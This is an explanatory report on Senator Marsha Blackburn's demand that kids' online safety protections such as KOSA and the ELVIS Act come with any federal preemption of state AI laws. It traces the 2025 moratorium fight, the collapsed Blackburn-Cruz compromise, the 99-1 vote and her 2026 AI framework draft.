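# Marsha Blackburn's demand for kids' online safety protections in any federal AI preemption deal

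## What did Blackburn want to protect when Congress moved to pause state AI laws?

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, has argued since the middle of 2025 that Congress should not block state laws on artificial intelligence (AI) until it has passed national protections, first of all for children online. She took up that position in a dispute over the moratorium, a proposal in President Donald Trump's budget bill to pause state AI regulation for ten years. She was mainly defending two pieces of legislation. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) is a federal bill that she and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, first introduced in 2022. The ELVIS Act is a 2024 Tennessee law that protects a person's voice against imitation, including by AI.

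### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Blackburn had supported federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, for more than a decade. In an interview with The Washington Times (2026), she dated this support to 2012, when by her account she and Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, filed the first online consumer privacy bill in the House of Representatives. She said the bill would have given the whole industry one set of rules and one regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices.

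Her later record fits that account. In August 2013 she and Welch became co-chairs of a House working group on privacy, as Inside Privacy's *Privacy Working Group Created in U.S. House of Representatives* reported. In 2015 they proposed a data breach bill that would have overridden stronger state laws, according to *Data Breach Bill Would Preempt State Law, Weaken FCC Authority* (2015) from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group. Two years later she introduced the BROWSER Act, which would generally have required internet providers and companies such as Google to get users' consent before collecting sensitive information. EPIC complained in *Rep. Blackburn Proposes Online Privacy Bill, Would Preempt Stronger State Protections* (2017) that this bill would also override better state protections. In 2019, by then a senator, she still advocated preemptive privacy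 legislation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Privacy Legislation Introduced, but Future Unclear* (2019) recorded that Blumenthal, her later partner on KOSA, was objecting at the time that such drafts undercut the states.

A federal law can leave the states more room than those bills did. Suppose Congress gives social media companies ten days to answer a report of harm to a child, and one state gives them five. If the federal law is a floor, companies must still meet the five-day deadline in that state. If it is a ceiling, as the BROWSER Act was by EPIC's description, no state can set a deadline shorter than ten days.

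Blackburn objected to the moratorium because it would have halted state rules without putting a federal rule in their place. She told The Washington Times that she badly wanted federal standards, but that stopping states from enforcing existing laws while everyone waited for Congress was a "really bad idea".

### The Kids Online Safety Act

Blackburn had reason to doubt that Congress would act quickly. The Senate passed KOSA by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the bill "did not receive a vote in the House", according to her office. She and Blumenthal reintroduced it on 14 May 2025 with the Senate leaders of both parties, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. A House committee had approved the AI moratorium the day before.

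The reintroduced bill, the U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025), covers social media, online video games, messaging apps and video streaming services that people under 17 use or are reasonably likely to use. It exempts email, broadband providers, schools, libraries and non-profit organisations, among others.

At its centre is a duty of care: a legal obligation on platforms to take reasonable care to prevent or reduce specified harms to minors. The duty attaches to "design features", the parts of a service that encourage minors to use it more often or for longer. Infinite scrolling, autoplay, push alerts, rewards for time spent, in-game purchases and appearance-altering filters all count, and so do automated systems that tailor what a user sees to that user's personal data. A platform must take care over such a feature wherever a reasonable and prudent person would agree that the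 harm was foreseeable and that the feature contributes to it. The listed harms are:

- eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behaviour;
- depression and anxiety, if a clinician could diagnose the symptoms and they relate to compulsive use;
- patterns of use that indicate compulsive use;
- physical violence, or online harassment serious enough to affect a major life activity;
- sexual exploitation and abuse;
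- the distribution, sale or use of narcotics, tobacco, cannabis, alcohol or gambling;
- financial harm from unfair or deceptive practices.

Suppose a video app sends push alerts to 14-year-olds through the night. The company would have to consider whether the alerts foreseeably contribute to compulsive use, which the bill defines as persistent, repetitive use that significantly affects activities such as sleeping, eating or learning. If they do, the company would have to take reasonable steps, perhaps by silencing them after bedtime.

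Other sections would require platforms to give known minors the most protective settings by default, let them opt out of personalised recommendations, and offer their parents tools to limit spending and screen time. Services with more than 10 million monthly American users would have ten days to answer a report of harm to a minor, and smaller ones would have 21.

The FTC would enforce all of this. State attorneys general could sue over the safeguards, disclosure and transparency sections but not over the duty of care. KOSA sets a floor for state laws, overriding them only where they conflict with it and leaving states free to give minors "greater protection". Blackburn's flagship bill therefore left states more room to legislate than her privacy bills had. Ariel Fox Johnson, a privacy lawyer, offered a reason in 2026, when Blackburn had put KOSA into a wider AI proposal. In *US Sen. Blackburn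 proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*, Duball quoted Johnson's view that a federal ceiling may be very difficult for children's protections because the states have passed so many laws and Congress so few.

The House held back in 2024 largely because of free speech concerns under the First Amendment, Duball reported. The duty of care was one of the sticking points, and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, lobbied against the bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) notes that civil liberties groups have argued the duty might be unconstitutional. A rule about autoplay doesn't restrict anyone's opinions, but recommendation systems are design features too. A company that fears liability for eating disorders or depression could lower its risk by showing minors less material on those subjects, including material that might help them. Even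 Gross, a neutral reporter, described KOSA in terms of content rather than design in *Changes made to AI moratorium amid bill's 'vote-a-rama'* (2025), writing that it would make companies act against harmful material "like posts about eating disorders".

The sponsors responded to critics in the bill itself, which does not require platforms to stop minors from deliberately searching for content or from reaching resources on preventing the listed harms. It also does not require platforms to verify anyone's age, and it bars government bodies from enforcing the duty based on the viewpoints users express.

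These clauses bind the government well enough on paper, but they do less to stop a cautious company from taking down lawful posts on its own. The Congressional Research Service also expects some operators might check ages anyway to be sure they comply. Some Democrats also distrust the FTC, which would enforce the bill. When a Senate committee advanced an amended KOSA in August 2026, Edward Markey of Massachusetts warned that it could be "weaponized against LGBTQ+ young people" and cited the FTC's conduct under Trump (Office of Senator Edward Markey's *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA* (2026)).

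### The ELVIS Act

KOSA was still a bill, but the ELVIS Act had been in force since 1 July 2024, so a pause on state enforcement could have taken away protections people already had.

Tennessee law had protected a person's name, photograph and likeness since 1984, but it did not mention voices, as the law scholar Jennifer Rothman pointed out (Rothman (2024), in *Tennessee Legislature Sends Right of Publicity Bill to Governor's Desk*). After software made it possible to clone a singer's voice, both chambers of the legislature voted unanimously to add voices to the law.

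The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* gives every individual a property right in his or her voice. "Voice" covers any sound, real or simulated, that is readily identifiable with a particular person. The older law dealt with advertising and similar commercial uses. The new one also lets people sue anyone who publishes, performs or distributes their voice or likeness knowing that the use is unauthorised. Either the artist or a record company with an exclusive contract can sue. News reporting, criticism, satire and parody are exempt to the extent that the First Amendment protects them.

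The most unusual clause covers the makers of imitation tools. Anyone who distributes an algorithm, software or service is liable if its "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular, identifiable person's photograph, voice or likeness, and the distributor knows that the person has not agreed. An app built to sing like one named star is plainly covered, but the distributor of a general music generator that can be prompted to do impressions could reasonably argue that impressions are not its primary purpose. The wording therefore looks narrower than the reading by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), which took the clause to be aimed at whoever is ultimately responsible for any AI model or platform that lets users create audio tracks.

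For Nashville, the ELVIS Act protected an industry as much as it protected privacy. When Governor Bill Lee signed it, his office credited the state's music industry with more than 61,617 jobs and $5.8 billion of Tennessee's economic output (Office of the Governor of Tennessee's *Gov. Lee Signs ELVIS Act Into Law* (2024)). Record labels, songwriters' societies and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA all backed the Act. Blackburn made the same case in June 2025, in remarks published by the Senate Commerce Committee. She said an artist's name, image, likeness and voice are "their stock and trade", and that a ten-year halt would leave artists exposed throughout. They had no federal law to rely on, because her own proposal, the NO FAKES Act, had not passed.

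### The moratorium in June 2025

The House passed its version of the moratorium on 22 May 2025 as part of the budget bill. It would have barred states from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" for ten years, according to *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, from the office of Senator Maria Cantwell. Cantwell, of Washington state, was the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. Supporters of the moratorium wanted relief from a patchwork of state laws. State lawmakers filed more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, according to Poynter (2025), and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that conflicting rules would hurt small businesses most.

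The House text simply banned state AI laws, which created a problem in the Senate. Most bills there need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a bill by refusing to end debate. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority pass a bill without facing a filibuster. But the Byrd Rule restricts reconciliation bills to budgetary matters, and the Senate parliamentarian, a non-partisan adviser, rules on what qualifies. A ban on state laws neither spends nor raises money, so it could stay in the bill only as what Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, call a "necessary term or condition" of federal spending.

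The 5 June text from Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, required states to observe the pause on state AI laws if they wanted money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme, a $42.45 billion fund for internet access in poorly served areas. The government had already committed that money to the states, and Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) reported that the Commerce Department would be able to take it back. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told Poynter that this was "really a strange bargain" for lawmakers with rural districts.

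Cruz then maintained that the condition applied only to a new $500 million fund. Cantwell disagreed, arguing that the drafting let officials withdraw the old grants and reissue them with the moratorium attached, so that new money worth 1.2 per cent of the programme put all of it at risk (Office of Senator Maria Cantwell's *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*). The parliamentarian cleared the provision on 22 June, reopened her review, and cleared it again on the understanding that the conditions applied only to the $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Cruz declared the issue settled. Arnold and Bullock, two lawyers who had examined the text, thought a court would still most likely apply the condition to the whole $42.45 billion, and as late as 30 June they considered the flaw unrepaired. A state like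 Tennessee could turn down a share of $500 million to keep its AI laws, but giving up its entire broadband grant would be much harder.

Supporters of the moratorium also disputed that it endangered the laws Blackburn cared about. Cruz insisted that his text "does not impact in any way the Elvis Act" (Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law*, 2025). The committee's majority said that it preserved state laws on likeness, along with "tech-neutral" laws on privacy and child safety (Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*). Cruz had a fair case on the ELVIS Act, which never uses the words "artificial intelligence" and protects a voice against any kind of simulation, although a developer could argue that its clause on algorithms and software regulates AI models. Child-safety laws were more exposed, because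 a state that restricts the algorithms behind a teenager's video feed is regulating a particular technology, and a company could well argue that such a feed is an automated decision system.

Blackburn sought to protect children's online safety, civil lawsuits over injuries, and existing state AI laws such as the ELVIS Act. Before the last weekend of June, she proposed exempting all three from the pause and shortening it from ten years to two. Axios published the terms on 26 June in *Blackburn pitched watered down state AI pause* (2025), with a statement from her spokesperson that she still opposed the provision but was willing to work with Cruz.

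## What did the five-year compromise with Ted Cruz say, and why did she abandon it?

On Sunday 29 June 2025 Blackburn and Cruz agreed to shorten the pause from ten years to five. Axios reported that she dropped a plan to strike the whole provision from the budget bill. In a statement she said Cruz had agreed "to exempt state laws that protect kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals", and that she looked forward to passing KOSA and an online privacy framework with him in the coming months. The pause would therefore have come before the federal protections, but by the end of Monday she was demanding that the protections come first.

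### The text

The Congressional Record (2025), the official transcript of Congress, prints the compromise in full as amendment 2602. It barred any state that accepted part of the new $500 million for broadband and AI infrastructure from enforcing, for five years after the budget bill became law, any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Under its broad definitions, an AI system was any software, hardware or tool that runs "in whole or in part" on AI.

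States could still enforce laws that mainly removed obstacles to AI. They could also enforce "generally applicable" laws, which govern conduct whether or not anyone uses AI, as a law against fraud does. Cruz's earlier text had exempted general laws too, but the compromise named examples:

- laws against deceiving consumers or treating them unfairly;
- laws on children's safety online;
- laws against sexual abuse imagery of children;
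- rights of publicity, meaning people's control over the use of their own identity;
- laws protecting someone's name, image, voice or likeness;
- the common law, meaning rules that judges have developed, such as negligence.

To be exempt, a law on the list had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" and in a way that reasonably served the law's broader purposes. As Arnold and Bullock (2025) pointed out in *The AI Moratorium* on the Sunday evening, the earlier text had no such test. Blackburn had therefore won a shorter pause and a list of protected subjects, but the amendment did not define the test, which also applied to general laws that had previously been exempt without one.

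### The ELVIS Act under the compromise

Tennessee's law on voices, the ELVIS Act, shows how the test could have worked. Suppose a company sells an app that sings in a Nashville star's voice, the star sues under the act, and the company argues that the moratorium blocks the claim.

The company would have to show that the ELVIS Act regulates AI, and a court would probably agree that it does. The Act never mentions AI, but it makes the distributor of such an app liable, and the app is plainly an AI system under the amendment's definition. Tennessee could object that the amendment restrained only states and their localities, whereas here an artist is suing. That objection has some force, although the amendment did list "civil liability" among the requirements that states could not impose on AI outside the exemptions.

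Tennessee would then cite the carve-outs, which include rights of publicity and the protection of a person's voice, so the ELVIS Act looks safe at this stage. The company might answer that the carve-outs are examples of general laws, and that a clause aimed at makers of cloning software isn't general. Tennessee should win that argument, because the senators named voice protection expressly.

Arnold and Bullock expected the ELVIS Act to fail the burden test. They argued that laws like it "almost exclusively target AI systems and outputs", so AI companies bear nearly all of the effect. They rejected the idea that the test might apply only to the last item on the list, the common law, because a comma separates the test from the whole list and because the common law is so general that it is the item least likely to burden AI unequally. Their grammatical argument is persuasive, but their description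 of the ELVIS Act is too sweeping, since the Act also covers a human impersonator and the unauthorised use of a photograph. Its clause on software is the vulnerable part, and a court could have blocked enforcement of that clause while leaving the rest in force.

Tennessee would have had an argument even there, because "disproportionate" could mean either heavier than the burden on other technologies or heavier than the law's purpose justifies. The software clause would be hard to defend under the first reading but much easier under the second, since stopping the sale of voice-cloning apps is a fairly direct way to protect voices. The amendment's mention of a law's "broader underlying purposes" supports the second reading. So does its separate rule on fees, which required states to treat AI in the same manner as comparable systems, because the senators could have written the burden test in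 those terms and didn't. Arnold and Bullock's prediction was reasonable, but a judge could have ruled the other way.

Judges would probably have made the final decision on the law itself. Arnold and Bullock thought any company or person facing enforcement could sue to stop it. Opponents of the deal said states would have to prove their laws passed the test, but the amendment did not specify who had to prove what, so the parties would have disputed that too.

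The Commerce Department would have controlled the money. Tennessee could have kept enforcing the ELVIS Act by turning down the new fund, and would have given up little by doing so. The amendment reserved $25 million for negotiating bulk discounts, leaving $475 million, or $9.5 million a state if split equally among fifty. An equal split of the existing $42.45 billion broadband programme would be $849 million a state. A state that took the new money and then broke the pause risked losing money from both, because the compromise kept the disputed clause on withdrawing grants.

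Cantwell thought states might not even be free to refuse the new money. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, she argued that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could reject a state's broadband plan until the state accepted the money. That depended on how Lutnick would use his powers. The wording of the withdrawal clause was a more definite problem, and Tennessee would have been unwise to rely on Cruz's assurance that taking a few million dollars would not endanger its existing grant.

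### Objections and defences

Critics attacked the burden test throughout Monday. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen called the revision "a clever Trojan horse" in the group's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium 'Revision'* (2025). He said the test undermined every consumer protection law the states had passed. That claim was too broad, since a fraud law that treats human and automated sellers alike puts no special burden on AI.

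A coalition of more than 130 organisations made a narrower and better argument, which Cantwell's side published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. The coalition wrote that states had passed many of their child safety laws in response to algorithms, so these laws "burden AI systems by design". For instance, a law that stops a video app from using a 13-year-old's viewing history to recommend clips to her applies almost entirely to an automated system. The carve-out for child online safety might therefore have protected the older, general laws but not the recent ones that parents' groups cared about most.

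Cantwell argued that the deal would affect more than children's safety laws. Since 1981, Arkansas has barred telemarketers from using automatic dialling machines with recorded messages. She argued that the pause would have blocked this law because it treats machine callers differently from human ones and so is not generally applicable. She also expected social media companies to invoke the burden test against lawsuits already in court. In one, dozens of state attorneys general accused Meta of designing its platforms to addict teenagers. Another was brought by families whose children had died attempting challenges they saw on TikTok. She called the deal "Section 230 on steroids", after the federal law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

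Blackburn could have discounted Cantwell, the provision's leading Democratic opponent, but other critics were harder for her to ignore. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, said on Bannon's programme that tech lobbyists had inserted a "semi-truck sized" loophole that would end protections for children and content creators. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, said the loophole caught "even the ELVIS Act". Songwriters of North America, which represents the kind of people Blackburn had said the compromise would protect, also opposed it. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, complained that the senators had drafted it without consulting the group and released it late at night. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, considered it worse than the ten-year version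 in one respect, because even common-law claims would now have to pass the burden test.

The free-market think tank R Street defended the deal in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. It argued that general laws had always been exempt and that the new list only made this clear. It expected states to stretch the exemption to "regulate AI without calling it such", the opposite of what the critics feared. It also thought five years would be a good start against a patchwork of state rules that could hold American companies back in competition with China.

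R Street was probably right that some legislatures would try to disguise AI rules as general ones. But that does not protect existing laws, which states had written before anyone proposed a burden test. R Street acknowledged the critics' reading of the test and disagreed with it, but did not explain what it thought "disproportionate" meant. The critics had the stronger case on whether the carve-outs would reliably protect the laws they named, which was what mattered to Blackburn. Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, also said lawsuits over the test might produce a new patchwork.

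### The withdrawal

Cantwell and Edward Markey filed an amendment on Monday to remove the moratorium altogether. MLex's *US Senators Cantwell, Markey issue amendment to strike state AI law pause* (2025) put their announcement at 5:17 pm in Washington. Blackburn's office then confirmed to Axios that the deal with Cruz was off. She said the wording was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and could let large technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She then stated the condition she has repeated ever since, that Congress could not block states from protecting their citizens until it passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and an online privacy framework.

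Her statement objected to the wording of the carve-outs and to any pause before Congress passed KOSA and a privacy law. A new draft without the burden test would have met most of the complaints about the carve-outs, but no redraft of the moratorium could have met the second objection that week. Asked whether the two sides were still negotiating over the text, her spokesperson replied that she now wanted the provision removed. Blackburn had accepted a pause without KOSA only a day earlier, so criticism of the wording is the more likely cause of her reversal, and the demand for federal legislation first looks like the position she moved to once the deal had failed. She also described KOSA imprecisely, since the version she had just reintroduced would have overridden only those state laws that conflicted with it.

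Cruz blamed outsiders for the agreement's collapse. On the Senate floor in the early hours of Tuesday 1 July, he said that it had "protected kids, protected the rights of creative artists" and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". He then listed those who had hated it, including China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten and "transgender groups". PBS noted that he left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also objected. In her reply, Blackburn agreed that there had been "problems with the language" and regretted that she and Cruz had not found a compromise to protect governors, state legislators and attorneys general, or to satisfy worried members of the House.

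Her main argument, as she told the Senate, was that "this body has proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology." Congress had not passed online privacy rules, the NO FAKES Act or the COPIED Act, a bill on tracing the origin of digital content. She said the states had acted instead, protecting children online and entertainers' likenesses.

### The 99-1 vote

Cruz had already conceded by the time Blackburn spoke. He called up the compromise, withdrew it, and suggested that the Senate adopt her amendment by voice vote, which doesn't record how each senator voted. He said many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". Blackburn asked for a recorded vote anyway.

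Her amendment, number 2814, read "Strike section 40012," which removed the $500 million along with the pause. Cantwell co-sponsored it, as did Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, and Markey, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025). The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 at around 4:30 am, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). The official roll call lists Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, as the only senator against. He was retiring, opposed the wider budget bill, and did not speak on the amendment before voting.

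The tally is a poor measure of how many senators opposed federal preemption. Cruz, who wrote the moratorium, was one of the 99. Once he gave up, his allies could no longer save the provision, and a vote to keep it would only have put them on record against state laws that protect children. The Senate never voted on the five-year version because Cruz had withdrawn it, so section 40012 still contained the ten-year pause when senators struck it.

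The count from before the collapse is a better guide to opinion. Axios calculated that if every Democrat voted to strike the provision, four Republicans would have to join them. Andrews counted four Republican senators, including Blackburn, who had spoken out against it from the start. Without her, the other three and the Democrats would have reached only a 50-50 tie, which the vice-president breaks. By that count, her change of mind decided the matter, and Cruz's claim that the deal "would have passed easily" supports this conclusion.

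The numbers don't include Republicans who had kept their doubts private, however. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska joined Collins as a sponsor of Blackburn's amendment, and nobody knows how either would have voted on a compromise that Blackburn still supported. Axios (2025) reported that the moratorium had been struggling for votes, partly because Republicans feared for their states' broadband grants. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, and other House members also said they would not approve a final bill containing the AI language. Blackburn's reversal almost certainly killed the compromise and turned a close contest into a lopsided defeat, but it is less certain that it also stopped a moratorium from becoming law.

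### The cost to Blackburn

Before he withdrew the amendment, Cruz told the Senate, "In this body, your word is your currency." He did not name Blackburn, but nobody else had made the deal with him. He could also punish her for breaking it, because as chairman of the Commerce Committee he chose which technology bills came up for a committee vote.

People close to the dispute told Axios that the broken alliance could hurt KOSA's chances in both chambers. Joseph Hoefer, the lead AI lobbyist at the firm Monument Advocacy, said that KOSA was already going to be hard to pass and that Blackburn's withdrawal had "frozen whatever momentum was left". He thought she had damaged trust in both the House and the Senate. A senior Democratic staffer thought Cruz was weakened too, because the vote exposed "cracks in his armor" as chairman.

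Hoefer's prediction is hard to judge because KOSA was already in trouble. House Republican leaders disliked its treatment of online content well before the AI dispute. Blackburn said in July 2025 that she remained "fully committed" to working with Cruz on the bill, but his committee did not advance an amended version until August 2026, thirteen months after the vote.

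## What has she asked for in return for preemption since July 2025?

"KOSA first" could mean passing KOSA before Congress votes on blocking state AI laws, or doing both in one law. Blackburn's statements in the summer and autumn of 2025 leaned towards separate laws, but since December 2025 she has proposed a combined one. Separate laws would put her in a stronger position, because she would have KOSA before the states gave anything up. In negotiations over a combined law, the other side can ask her to weaken KOSA.

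### From separate laws to one law

In *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), a release from her office on the day of the 99-1 vote, she opposed any limit on the states "until Congress passes" laws like KOSA and an online privacy framework, the same condition she had set the day before. This most naturally means that KOSA must pass before any preemption, but a single law containing both the protections and preemption would also meet her condition once the president signed it. She clearly ruled out only pausing state laws first and passing the protections later, which she had accepted two days earlier.

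She repeated the condition in October, in an interview for a CNBC summit on AI. She called a federal preemption standard "imperative" but said states had to fill the gap until Congress was willing to "say no to the big tech platforms" (*Blackburn to CNBC* (2025), from her office). She again put federal action before any limit on the states, but did not make clear whether one law could do both.

Republican leaders soon tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. Adams (2025) reported in *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA* that Cruz and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, had circulated language for it. The leaders were also reportedly considering combining preemption with children's online safety rules (Tech Brew, *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws*, 2025). Blackburn's public position fit such a deal. Her spokesperson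 said she wanted federal standards that would "protect children, consumers, creators, and conservatives" (Fox News, *Artificial intelligence will be a 'fundamental infrastructure' for every company*).

In December she was more specific about the children's rules, calling the duty of care "critical" in *Blackburn Calls on Congress to Pass Senate Version of KOSA* (2025) while House Republicans were floating a version without one. Bloomberg Government reported in *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) that Scalise had by then conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, and negotiators left it out. It is unclear how much Blackburn influenced that decision. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the idea lacked support.

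Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025. Because an executive order cannot repeal state laws, it called for lawsuits against states over their AI laws and told agencies to use other means, including withholding federal funds. It also called for a national law that would override conflicting state laws while protecting children, copyrights and communities and preventing censorship. The Washington Times noted that this list closely matched the "four Cs" of Blackburn's slogan: children, creators, conservatives and communities. She had discussed a national framework with Trump, who sent her to work with David Sacks, his AI adviser.

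Eight days after the order, Blackburn's office published *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which put KOSA and the NO FAKES Act inside "one federal rulebook." This is the clearest evidence that she would accept protections and preemption together. In her January 2026 interview with The Washington Times, she still objected to blocking state laws while waiting for Congress, but a combined law would avoid that wait. She described her coming draft as a "first stab" that others would pick apart. The White House talks she was leading in June 2026 were also about a combined package, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

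Taken together, her statements rule out preemption before KOSA but not preemption alongside it.

### The missing privacy framework

Blackburn has largely dropped the online privacy framework she named in July 2025 from her demands. She chaired a Senate hearing on online privacy that month, and in October she told CNBC that "you have to have an online consumer privacy protection bill". In her December summary, she proposed something narrower, a right to sue companies that train AI on a person's data without explicit consent.

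The draft she released in March 2026 has 17 titles, none of them a general privacy law, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. It would protect minors' data and let people switch to recommendations that don't rely on their personal data. The official summary no longer lists the right to sue over training data. Blackburn still described that right in April in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but she may have been repeating the December plan.

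Blackburn's *Data Privacy* page still calls for a national privacy law, but her draft would set no general privacy rules for a company that collects adults' browsing histories for advertising. She has therefore stopped demanding such rules in return for preemption.

### The March 2026 draft

Blackburn released the 291-page text on 18 March 2026 as a discussion draft, to get comments before introducing it as a bill. She said the president had asked her to "take a shot at drafting this", according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape*. A White House spokesperson said only that the White House was having "productive conversations" with legislators.

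Title IV is KOSA, including the duty of care from the Senate version. Title V, the GUARD Act, comes from a bill by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. It would bar minors from AI companions (chatbots that act as friends or partners) and require companies to verify the age of every chatbot user. A company whose chatbot solicits a minor for sexual conduct or encourages self-harm could face fines of up to $100,000 per offence.

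Title I would put a separate duty of care on chatbot developers, requiring them to use reasonable care in designing, developing and operating chatbots to prevent foreseeable harm to users of any age. The FTC would write minimum safeguards. If a developer's tests showed that its chatbot sometimes encourages users to stop taking prescribed medicine, the harm would be foreseeable, and releasing the chatbot without trying to fix the problem would probably breach the duty.

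Title XII is the NO FAKES Act, sponsored by Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, with Blackburn among its leading supporters. It would give everyone a federal property right in their voice and visual likeness, which they could license and would survive their death. People who distribute an unauthorised digital replica would be liable, and so would platforms that knowingly host one. Damages could reach $750,000 per work, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The title would override state claims over digital replicas but spare state laws that existed before a cut-off date. Tennessee's ELVIS Act should therefore survive if that date falls after 2024, but Tennessee might not be able to pass a stronger law on AI replicas later.

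Title III would repeal Section 230, the platforms' liability shield, two years after enactment. Blackburn's December summary had proposed only to reform it by encouraging filtering tools for parents. Today, if someone posts a false accusation on a local forum, the victim can sue the author but generally not the forum. After the repeal, the victim could sue both, though the forum might still win on other grounds.

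Title XV of the draft would declare that unauthorised copying for AI training is not fair use, overriding whatever the courts decide in pending cases. Fair use is the doctrine that allows some copying of protected works without permission, and AI developers rely on it to defend training their models on books and songs. Title XIII would let copyright owners who believe in good faith that a developer has used their work obtain a subpoena to find out.

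### Which state laws would survive

The draft leaves many state rules in place, although it promises a single rulebook. Titles IV and V let states give children greater protection. Under Section 1701, nothing in the act overrides a "generally applicable law" that may address AI, such as common law or sector-specific rules.

Brenda Leong, a lawyer at the firm ZwillGen, told Duball that state bias-audit requirements would likely survive because Section 1701 "broadly preserves" generally applicable laws. That reasoning is open to challenge because a law requiring employers to commission a yearly racial-bias audit of any AI hiring tool, for example, singles out AI. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, points out that experts disagree about the phrase "generally applicable", but that it is at least supposed to describe laws that don't single out AI.

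Leong's conclusion is probably right anyway. Section 1701 protects certain laws without banning the rest. To defeat the audit rule, an employer would have to find another part of the act that overrides it. The closest is Title VIII, which would require yearly outside audits of high-risk AI systems for political bias. A company can commission audits for both political and racial bias, so the two rules don't conflict. The employer would have a better argument if the state ordered changes to the tool that the federal auditors then treated as political discrimination.

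Blackburn's draft uses subject-matter preemption, which overrides state laws only on topics the federal law covers, and on some of those topics it would still let states go further. The 2025 moratorium, by contrast, would have blocked every state AI law that did not fit an exemption. According to the National Law Review, the December version of Blackburn's draft would have overridden state laws about catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. But Barnes & Thornburg advised clients not to assume they could retire their state compliance programmes. Under the draft, technology companies would take on a great deal of new liability in return for little relief from state law.

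### The White House framework

The White House published recommendations to Congress on 20 March 2026, two days after Blackburn's draft. Both would protect children and restrict digital replicas, but they differ sharply on preemption, copyright and liability. The comparison below draws on Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) and an analysis by the law firm Proskauer.

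| Subject | Blackburn's draft | White House framework |
|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Survive unless a particular title overrides them | Congress should override those that impose "undue burdens" and stop states from regulating AI development |
| Children | Duty of care on platforms; no AI companions for minors | Parental controls, age checks, and features to reduce sexual exploitation and self-harm |
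| Training on copyrighted work | Not fair use without permission | Lawful in the administration's view, but for the courts to decide |
| Voice and likeness | Federal property right | Congress should consider federal protection |
| Liability | New grounds for suing AI developers; repeal of Section 230 | States should not penalise developers for other people's unlawful use of their models |

In *This Senator Penned First Draft of Trump's Federal AI Guidebook*, an article for the conservative outlet The Daily Signal, Mitchell (2026) says that Blackburn's draft sets a floor for child safety while the White House framework sets a ceiling. The framework is not a strict ceiling, because it would let states apply their general child protection laws to AI.

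Blackburn's draft would let a state keep a law requiring companion chatbots to alert parents when a teenager mentions suicide, because it would count as a greater protection. Under the framework, the same law would be at risk because it applies only to AI and Congress might consider it an undue burden. Trump's December order had seemed to offer states more than the framework does. Duball reported that the recommendations the order commissioned were supposed to avoid overriding state laws on children's online safety.

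### Her red lines

In the Daily Signal interview, published on 17 April 2026, Blackburn accepted that her draft would need "additions and subtractions" to pass both chambers, but she insisted on the Senate version of KOSA and the GUARD Act. She objected that the House version of KOSA "deletes a duty of care and the product safety standards", and said the design standard "has to be there".

These terms are narrower than her draft and firmer than what she demanded in July 2025. They leave out privacy, copyright and Section 230, so she could presumably trade those away. But a bill called the Kids Online Safety Act would no longer be enough if it lacked the duty of care.

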